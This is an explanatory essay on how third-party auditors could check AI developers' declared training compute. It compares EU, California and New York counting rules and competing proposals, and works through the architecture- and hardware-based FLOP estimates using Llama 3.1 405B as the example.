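# Measuring and Estimating Training Compute in Third-Party Audits of AI Developers

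## What an auditor of training compute is asked to check

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, under a stated rule for which operations count. In an audit of training compute, someone outside the company checks the figure it declares. Governments care about this figure because it tends to rise with what a model can do, and because the machinery behind it is expensive and hard to hide. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, developers of general-purpose models above a set amount of training compute take on extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), adds that the figure is practical to use because a developer can roughly estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

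Some recent proposals would extend audits beyond single models. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide all their computing among research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check those reports.

### How training uses up computation

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The training program works through an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the forward pass, it uses the parameters to predict each next token in a batch of text. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and in which direction to change it. Then it changes the parameters slightly and takes the next batch. Almost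 all of the arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions. A count of FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a rate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the total "compute" and the rate "computational power". The total is relevant to whether a customer has carried out a training run of a given size, and the rate to how much capacity the customer has at a given moment.

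An auditor can't work out how much computation a cluster (a set of chips connected by a fast network) did from its peak speed alone. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of close to 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. Erben and colleagues put the training of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 1,200 years at peak speed. Meta used a cluster of 16,384 H100s, which would have finished in 27 days at peak speed. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and language-model training typically reaches only 20% to 60% of the peak. At those rates, the same training would take between six weeks and four and a half months.

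Companies often record compute in a different unit, the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that most developers train on.) An H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at its peak, 1.4 × 10^18 at 40% of peak, and none if it stands idle as a spare, but the company's records may show one GPU-hour in every case. Counting GPU-hours takes little more than a clock and a list of machines, but the total doesn't show how much computation the machines did. GPU-hours from different types of chip also aren't directly comparable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a company-wide log in GPU-hours, but would first convert every type of chip into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents".

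Training also has stages, starting with pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns by predicting large amounts of text. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the parameters afterwards, such as fine-tuning on example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Pre-training used to account for nearly all training compute. By a rough calculation of Erben and colleagues, one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of training compute. This shift makes an auditor's work harder, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend part of their time on inference (running a model to get output, as opposed to adjusting it), which is also what they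 do when they serve customers.

### Right, complete, and used for what?

People who call for compute audits want answers to at least three questions, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

The narrowest question for an auditor is whether the developer's declared compute figure is correct. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, and extra legal duties begin at 10^25. The developer has a motive to understate the figure, so the auditor has to find out whether the training run stayed below the threshold.

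An auditor is also asked to check whether any computation is missing. The figure of 8 × 10^24 could be correct for the run it describes while a second run, on rented machines in another country, never appears in the records. Examining the records of the first run, however closely, can't rule out the second. Erben and colleagues therefore treat undeclared runs as a separate problem from under-reported ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the task in much the same way. In its scheme, inspectors first confirm that declared uses of AI chips are what the developer claims. They then look for undeclared uses by accounting for the activity of every known data centre and making sure that no hidden data centres exist.

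A list of the chips a company owns isn't enough to establish how much computing it uses either, because some developers mostly rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which describes the method behind an outside estimate of the computing that five large developers use, distinguishes use from ownership for this reason. A full account of a company's computing would still be valuable because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, confidence about how a company used large amounts of computing helps to rule out unaudited systems, or at least to limit how big they could be.

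Whether a declared figure is missing any computation depends on the counting rule, which defines what the figure should include. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments, even though these use a lot of computing. A developer that omits its failed runs has therefore declared correctly under their rule, but has left out computation it should have declared if the rule includes all research.

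An auditor may also be asked to check what the computing was used for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the uses that one might want to tell apart: pre-training, later training, evaluation, experiments, inference inside the company (coding agents, for instance) and service to outside customers. To show what a published breakdown might look like, Dean and Larsen invent a company that uses 64% of its computing for research that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers, while 7% stands idle. Another 2% serves customers and produces results that the company later trains on. Those GPU-hours fit both the research and customer categories, and nobody could use an instrument attached to the chips to determine which one to put them in. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capability research, and they would sort the jobs using both AI classifiers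 and human judgement.

It is unclear how ready companies are to answer this question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the feasibility as moderate to high, because companies probably track their computing closely to control costs, and identifies sorting as the main difficulty. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic as assessing its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". That remark is about planning, and a company can plan its computing as one pool and still log every job, so the two accounts may well be compatible. However, the logs might not sort jobs into the categories an auditor wants.

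### What makes a check an audit

An audit requires a claim, a criterion for judging it, evidence that the auditor obtains, and a conclusion, so a compute figure published by a developer is by itself a report rather than an audit.

An auditor might be asked to check the claim "we trained this model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP". The criterion has to include the counting rule and how much error is acceptable, since otherwise two honest people can look at the same cluster and disagree. In the conclusion, the auditor has to state how confident they are (the assurance level) and should say what remains open. Dean and Larsen want every disclosure to list the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate.

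Most proposals are weakest on evidence. If the developer selects and supplies the logs, the auditor can check the arithmetic and whether the account is consistent, but cannot independently verify the facts. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing two separate calculations of the same figure, but acknowledge that this would not detect fraudulent reporting, since the inputs come from the developer. They write that direct verification would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

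Records held by someone other than the developer are a partial remedy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a scheme in which auditors would review a cloud company's allocation logs, billing records and usage data for each customer. A cloud company that bills by the hour has its own reasons to record accurately which chips each customer had and for how long. But some developers are closely tied to their cloud company, or are part of the same firm, which makes these records much less independent.

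*Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, stresses that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. It lists four routes to outside verification: audits by people, software that leaves tamper-resistant records, mechanisms in the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. It notes that audits require some access and some trust.

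According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors' stated job is to monitor the safety of models, which is a different task from checking how much computing went into them.

### Measuring and estimating

A driver who wants to know how much fuel a trip took could fit a meter to the fuel line and read it at the end. She could also multiply the distance, 500 km, by the 6 litres per 100 km in the car's brochure and get 30 litres. The meter reading is a measurement because it comes from an instrument that responds to the quantity itself and has a known calibration and error. The 30 litres is an estimate, calculated from other quantities through a formula and assumptions. If the road went over a mountain pass, the estimate is wrong,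 and repeating the multiplication would not reveal the error.

The difference between measuring and estimating is one of degree. It depends on how many assumptions lie between the reading and the quantity, and on whether anyone has tested them against a known amount. A typical fuel meter, for example, counts the turns of a small rotor and converts them to litres using the maker's figure for how much fuel passes with each turn. Fuel expands when it warms up, so the conversion holds only within some range of temperatures. The meter therefore relies on a formula and assumptions too, but it is more trustworthy because somebody has run a known volume through it and recorded how far off the reading was.

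The same instrument can therefore measure one thing and only estimate another. A power meter in a data centre measures electricity well, but to get from electricity to arithmetic, the auditor needs a model of how much power a given kind of work draws on a given chip. Baker and colleagues accordingly describe the total that inspectors would get from power meters as an estimate. The phrase "measured in FLOP", which is common in policy documents, names a unit and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone measured the compute directly. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the compute "measured in FLOP" is the product of peak speed, utilisation, running time and number of chips, so it is still a calculation from the chip's advertised speed, though with better inputs.

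Experts who advise public bodies disagree about which side of this line training compute falls on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board scientists write that people can measure and verify compute "in technically viable ways", and give operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as examples. Erben and colleagues conclude that the two standard methods yield "only an approximation", because driver settings, compiler optimisations and differences in the chips' instruction sets can all change the true count of operations. The scientists' brief doesn't necessarily represent the UN's views, and the study by Erben and colleagues doesn't commit the Commission, which published it.

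Erben and colleagues are not consistent about this. In a table of development stages, they write that direct measurement becomes possible once training starts, and they promise "perfect accuracy" when it ends. In an annex, they describe the hardware-based method as measuring compute directly. But that method multiplies a datasheet speed by a running time and a utilisation rate, and no instrument counts the operations, so the result is also an estimate and their cautious statement is better supported.

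Part of the conflict with the UN brief is only apparent. Operations per second, memory and connections describe what a cluster can do, and an inspector can establish them without learning what the cluster did over four months. But the Board's scientists go further elsewhere, listing the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things outsiders could verify today or in the near future. They give no margin of error for this and cite no trial. Their optimism also depends on cooperation. They report that expert opinion on using verification built into the chips between rival states ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

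An auditor with access to the company has an easier task and may not need an exact count. The precision needed depends on how close the developer's declared compute is to the legal limit. An error of 50% would still leave a developer that declares a tenth of the limit well under it, but an error of 10% could put one that declares 95% over it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators openly accept the imprecision by writing an allowed margin of error into the reporting standard.

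## What the rules count and how exact they must be

A declared figure can be right or wrong only under a fixed counting rule. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by having it play against itself, is an extreme example. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP by Erben and colleagues' estimate. Training the network on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP. Someone who counts the search would therefore get a total more than 500 times that of someone who counts only the training step, without either having misread anything. Erben and colleagues would include the search because it produces training examples that depend on the network's state at that moment.

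### The European Commission's rule

The most detailed official rule is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. It is used to apply two thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and may pose "systemic risk", which brings the extra duties. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 for the lower threshold, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that it came to see several of its original reference models, which were research projects by academics and non-profits, as unrepresentative.

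The two thresholds use different counting rules. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model has crossed 10^25, the developer must count "cumulative" compute, which covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. One model can therefore have two correct figures, so an auditor has to know which one the developer declared.

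The cumulative total includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one, unless that data is publicly accessible. Computation spent on discarded samples also counts. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

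The European Commission excludes evaluations and other purely diagnostic work from the total, along with research that helps the model only through lessons people learn from it. It also excludes the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the chips' workload by about a third but adds nothing to the declared figure, so an auditor who starts from chip activity would have to subtract the extra work.

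Some of these distinctions will be hard to audit. The compute used to generate rejected samples counts if the developer trained on the rest of the batch, but the compute used in a synthetic data experiment that failed altogether does not. The chips do the same work in both cases, so the auditor has to find out what the developer did with the output. The exemption for public data also looks easy to exploit. Read literally, it would allow a developer to publish its own synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total.

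### The 30% margin

Developers may use any method of calculation. The European Commission describes a hardware-based method, which starts from chip usage, and an architecture-based method, which starts from the model's design and the amount of training data. With any method, the developer must believe that the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate".

The percentage applies to the reported figure, which matters near a threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is in effect stating that the true amount lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the threshold. The whole range is below the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24. A developer that used 1.25 × 10^25 could report 9.7 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. Under the guidelines, developers should notify the Commission if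 their estimate meets the threshold and otherwise monitor their compute closely, but there is no instruction for an estimate whose margin includes the threshold. Presumably the margin doesn't move the threshold itself, which is in the Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Compliance depends on the developer's own "best judgement". If an auditor finds that a figure was off by 40%, the developer may still have complied if it had good reason to believe the figure was more accurate. The European Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and an auditor would need those documents to judge whether an error was honest or careless.

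The margin is this wide partly because developers have to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. They have to estimate it that early because the Act gives them only two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold. A 30% margin seems reasonable for a forecast, but the same margin applies to a run that finished months ago, when the developer knows how many chips it used and how much text it processed. Notifications must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25. With the full margin, that figure could mean anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second digit adds very little information.

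The margin has a larger effect on companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on the duties of a "provider" (the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market) if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. If the company calculates a share of 30%, just under the limit, and both its own figure and the original developer's could be off by 30%, the true share could be anywhere between 16% and 56%. This may rarely matter for now, since the European Commission predicts in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will stay well below a third.

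### California and New York

Two American state laws set their threshold ten times higher and specify much less. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Because integer operations count, a developer can't get under the threshold by switching to a whole-number format. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or distillation, and it doesn't prescribe a method of calculation or a tolerance.

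New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same figure of 10^26 operations, but also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million. The act also covered models that a developer distills from such a model, if their own computing cost more than $5 million. That version likewise gave no method for counting operations and no tolerance. Lawmakers have since amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

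If a rule states no tolerance, a single operation over the limit is enough in principle for the rule to apply, although no available method could detect so small an excess. An auditor checking a declaration of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP under California's law would have to choose the method and the acceptable error, and the developer could object to either.

### Three proposals

Three other sets of rules fill these gaps differently. *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, generally counts the operations that go into the finished model and tries to keep the burden of reporting low. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the JRC, would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, including computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Casper,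 Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, start from what the developer spends on the whole project. They worry that developers will move their compute into any activity the rules exempt, and they accuse the Forum of creating such loopholes.

The sharpest disagreement is about discarded runs. The Frontier Model Forum leaves them out because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them, and Erben and colleagues leave them out because they see them as contributing to the general progress of the field. Casper and colleagues would count them, because developers often train several versions and keep the one that performs best. That selection improves the product, so the rejected versions were part of making it. The European Commission doesn't mention abandoned runs by name, though its exemption for lessons learnt by people seems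 to cover many of them. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of synthetic data when a developer trains five versions and picks one. If the 90 rejected synthetic samples count because the developer needed them to find the best 10, the four rejected versions ought to count for the same reason.

Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data if the data could just as well train a different model, because they regard that computation as part of making a dataset. They don't want to penalise a company for generating data itself when a competitor can buy the same data elsewhere. They acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, and the Commission followed the preamble. Casper and colleagues would count it too, but would exempt open resources that a developer obtains free from others.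 To stop developers from using this exemption for material they publish themselves, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, say, the six months before development began. The Forum's brief has no rule on synthetic data.

Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", usually a larger one. It takes compute to train the teacher, to run the teacher to produce the outputs that the student learns from, and to train the student. Everyone counts training the student. Erben and colleagues would also count running the teacher, but not training it. The Commission also exempts the teacher's training, and its general rule seems to include running the teacher, though the Commission doesn't address that directly. The Forum has no rule on distillation.

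Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, which excluded the cost of training R1. They have a good point about what such a figure conveys to a reader, but their principles include no rule for a teacher with several students. If a developer counts all of the teacher's training compute toward each of five students, the five declarations will add up to far more computation than the company performed, which would confuse an auditor trying to reconcile them with the company's total.

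The proposals also differ on merged models. A developer can create a new model by averaging the parameters of several trained ones. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for any shared ancestor once, then add the compute each model used separately. If the developer instead combines existing models into a mixture-of-experts model (one that activates only some of its parts for each token), they would count only the largest of them. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then give a total of 10^25, before any further training. The same ten would give 10^26 under the European Commission's rule, which adds up the compute used to produce all the weights that go in. Erben and colleagues recognise that a developer could hide compute this way, but they saw no sign of this happening and chose the simpler rule. The Frontier Model Forum adds the models' compute together if the developer then trains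 the combined model as a whole. Casper and colleagues don't discuss merging, but they count everything the project used, which would presumably include the compute for every merged model.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage them. Erben and colleagues advise against judging a technique by its intended outcome, because training for safety can also make a model more capable. An auditor would also have to judge a developer's motives to apply such an exemption. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and would require a written justification that others can audit.

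The rules also differ in how much imprecision they allow. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They argue that this is tolerable because thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

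They would also allow an average of a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate to determine whether a model is over the threshold, but the main text calls for the geometric mean and the annex for the harmonic mean. If the two estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, which is under it.

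### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer has trained a model using a teacher model it also built, and an auditor knows exactly how much computation each activity used. The figures below are invented. Generating the synthetic text takes about a quarter as much computation as pre-training, which is high but not unheard of. Epoch AI estimates about the same share for Microsoft's phi-4, a model known for its heavy use of synthetic data.

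| Activity | FLOP | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.4 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning, including the answers the model generates | 1.0 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Running the teacher | 0.5 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic text | 1.8 × 10^24 | left out | counted |
| Abandoned training runs | 2.5 × 10^24 | left out | counted |
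| Training the teacher | 7.0 × 10^24 | left out | counted |
| **Total** | | **8.9 × 10^24** | **2.02 × 10^25** |

The total more than doubles, from well below the EU threshold to twice the threshold, even though every reading is correct. As a percentage of the smaller total, the difference is more than four times the Commission's margin. Under the Commission's own rule, the synthetic text counts but the abandoned runs and the teacher's training don't, which gives 1.07 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Erben and colleagues' 20% allowance could reduce the lowest total further. Reinforcement learning and running the teacher together make up 17% of their total, so if a developer can leave out activities it doesn't have to track in detail, it could declare 7.4 × 10^24.

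An auditor given only a total couldn't tell which of these rules the developer had used. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised report, with a justification for every exemption and estimate. This requirement seems the most useful of their principles for an auditor, and it doesn't depend on the others. An auditor who has the six rows of the table can check each one separately and calculate the total under whichever rule the law adopts.

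### Does the count still track what a model can do?

Even an exact count under an agreed rule is of little use if training compute no longer indicates what models can do. Epoch AI argues that this link is weakening, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model. Reinforcement learning for reasoning appears to add much more capability per operation than pre-training does. Epoch compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

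That comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. The version of o1 that Epoch AI used also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from computation at the time of use. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the scores come from a single model during training. It scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch warns that a future model could stay far below a threshold and still exceed the abilities that the threshold was meant to catch.

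Erben and colleagues defend thresholds against a similar critique by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. They accept that smaller models will keep catching up with larger ones. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, so the threshold doesn't have to cover every dangerous model. In their view, its purpose is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. They would raise it to 10^26 FLOP for that purpose and review it twice a year.

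The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the study, and Alexander Erben both commented on a draft of the Epoch AI essay. The essay also acknowledges that the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that use the most compute, and that a threshold can still identify which models deserve scrutiny. I think the defence works as long as the threshold is only a first filter. It gets weaker if the compute that the rules leave out, such as that used to train teacher models and reward models, comes to account for much of a model's capability, because even ranking models by declared compute could then be misleading.

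A developer could also omit an entire training stage and stay within the 30% margin. In one of Epoch's examples, R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score from 10% to 71%. A developer that declared only the pre-training of such a model would break the Commission's rule to count all computation that updates the parameters, but the missing computation would equal only about 20% of the reported figure.

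## Calculating compute from a developer's records

Developers normally record a model's design, how much text it trained on, and which chips trained it and for how long, but not how many operations those chips performed. The architecture-based estimate and the hardware-based estimate are the two standard methods for calculating the number of operations, in FLOP, from these records.

### Why six operations per parameter per token

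The architecture-based estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. To see where the six comes from, it helps to follow one parameter through one token's worth of training.

In the forward pass, the chip multiplies a parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, lists the arithmetic in each layer of Llama 3, and every matrix product in the list has a factor of 2 for this reason. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

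The backward pass starts from a number g, which measures how much the error would change if that running sum changed slightly. The chip multiplies g by x to find how changing w would affect the error, and adds the result to a total for the batch. It also multiplies g by w to find how changing x would affect the error, and adds the result to the contributions from the other parameters that multiplied x. The calculation for the previous layer depends on this sum. These two multiplications and two additions make four operations per parameter, or 4N per token for the whole model. The forward and backward passes together take 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all of training.

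The chips also have to update the parameters, but only once per batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes batches of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 16.8 million tokens. The forward and backward passes for such a batch take about 100 million operations per parameter, so the few operations per parameter that the update adds are negligible.

The formula is still standard. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies it to a dozen models. The results range from 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

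### When the formula needs correcting

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N has to be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, an auditor who sets N to the total will overestimate the compute 15-fold. The formula also fails for convolutional image models, which apply the same parameters to many parts of each image.

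A developer may also set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, so that a suitable chip can skip them. Erben and colleagues would count only the non-zero parameters, while Casper and colleagues would count every multiplication the hardware carries out, including multiplications by zero. The two totals differ only if the chip doesn't skip the zeros.

Developers sometimes add new parts to a finished model and train only those. When Meta connected an image encoder to Llama 3, for example, it left the language model's own parameters unchanged. For a frozen parameter, the chip can skip multiplying g by x and the addition that goes with it, but it must still do the other four operations if any parts further back are trainable. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations instead of six for each frozen parameter. If nothing further back is trainable, the chip doesn't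 need a backward pass there, and the count is two.

Recomputation raises the number. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six: two forward, two for the repeat and four backward. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports that the training-time formula supplied with Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, uses eight. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission leave the repeat out of the declared figure, an exclusion that Casper and colleagues call a loophole. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputation, so the exclusion doesn't affect the count for that part of the run.

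The largest omission for ordinary language models is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Some of that arithmetic multiplies values from different tokens with each other and involves no parameters, so N doesn't reflect it. *LIMINAL* lists two such products per layer, one to compare the tokens and one to combine information from them. Each takes 2 operations per token, times the width of the layer, times the length of the text. With the backward pass, that makes

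12 × layers × width × length

extra operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 2.0 × 10^11 operations per token to the 2.4 × 10^12 that 6N gives, or 8%. On sequences of 131,072 tokens, it adds 3.2 × 10^12, which is more than everything in 6N. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on texts of over 100,000 tokens.

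Even the detailed formula requires a choice about which comparisons between tokens to count. A language model uses only earlier tokens to predict the next one, so half of the possible comparisons have no effect, and efficient software skips most of that half. The operation count in Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B includes all possible comparisons. Counting only those that have an effect gives an addition of 4% instead of 8% for the shorter sequences.

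### Chips, peak speed, time and utilisation

The hardware-based estimate is

C = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours they ran gives GPU-hours, and the datasheet gives the chips' peak speed. The usual measure of utilisation is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of that peak speed used for the operations the model's design requires.

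Engineers calculate MFU from how fast the model processes text in training, rather than reading it from the chip. Meta reported that its earlier LLaMA 65B processed about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 chips. At 6 × 65 billion operations per token, that comes to 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. The A100's peak for 16-bit numbers is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the utilisation was about 47.5%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* gives 49.46% for the same throughput because it also counts the operations used in attention.

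Auditors therefore can't use the developer's MFU to check the architecture-based estimate independently. If they multiply that MFU by the number of chips, the peak speed and the running time, the chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving operations per token times the number of tokens, which is the architecture-based estimate again. If a developer understated its tokens by a third, the MFU it calculated would also be a third too low, so the two estimates would still agree, and the only clue would be an unusually low MFU.

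Without the developer's MFU, an auditor can still use the hardware records to calculate an upper limit on training compute, since no chip exceeds its peak speed. An H100 performs at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour in a 16-bit format, so a training run in that format with fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have reached 10^25 FLOP. The auditor only needs to confirm the chip-hours and the number format to rule this out. For a best estimate, the auditor has to assume an MFU, and the typical range of 20% to 60% gives a highest estimate three times the lowest.

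### Which peak speed?

A chip has several peak speeds because it works faster on numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia lists 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. Using the FP8 figure for a BF16 training run doubles the compute estimate.

Nvidia's benchmarks for Llama 3.1 405B show why a utilization percentage must be multiplied by the peak it is based on. Nvidia projects that 576 H100s would need 98 days to train the model on a trillion tokens in BF16, at 55% of the BF16 peak, or 62 days in FP8, at 44% of the FP8 peak. Both calculations give 2.65 × 10^24 FLOP, because the model and the text are the same. Combining the 98 days and the 55% with the FP8 peak would give 5.3 × 10^24, double the correct figure. The percentage is lower for FP8 only because the peak is twice as high. The chips would do more work per day in FP8 and finish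 more than a month earlier.

Datasheets can cause another error of the same size. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for matrices in which half the entries are zero, and for the H100 in BF16 the doubled speed is the same 1,979 trillion operations per second. The doubled speed applies only if the developer trained with that pattern of zeros.

Most training runs mix number formats. Meta did most of the multiplication for Llama 3 in BF16 but added up the gradients, which determine how each parameter should change, in a 32-bit format. This hardly affects the estimate because matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of the computation. A chip that trains one model in a 16-bit format while running another in FP8 is harder to account for. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format in that case, and accept that this may overestimate the total.

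Number formats affect peak speed, but they shouldn't affect what counts as one operation. The Frontier Model Forum states that every numerical operation counts the same, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues depart from this in a footnote about BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit. They suggest changing the formula from 6ND to 0.16ND because the arithmetic takes about 38 times less energy. The formula would then measure energy instead of counting operations, so a BitNet model's figure would no longer be comparable with those of other models.

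### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta has published nearly all the inputs for one large model, so an outsider can work through both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's declared figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. The match is weak evidence that the figure is right, since Meta probably used the same formula.

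The parameter count is easy to check from the published design. Each of the 126 layers has four attention matrices and three larger matrices, and their dimensions give 3.19 billion parameters per layer. Adding the two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back brings the total to 405.8 billion.

A more detailed count includes the compute used for attention. About 800 billion of the tokens came from the stage in which Meta trained the model on long texts. If all of those were in sequences of 131,072 tokens and the rest in sequences of 8,192, and only the useful half of the comparisons is counted, attention adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The long texts make up 5% of the tokens but account for nearly half of that addition. This brings the total to about 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the 4.06 × 10^25 from Erben and colleagues' own detailed calculation. They conclude that the simple formula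 is good enough in most cases, since it misses only about 6%. Counting all the comparisons, as Nvidia does, would bring the total to 4.35 × 10^25 FLOP.

These detailed figures probably overstate the attention work somewhat. Meta lengthened the sequences in six stages, so not all 800 billion tokens were in full-length sequences. It also prevented attention between tokens from different documents in the same sequence.

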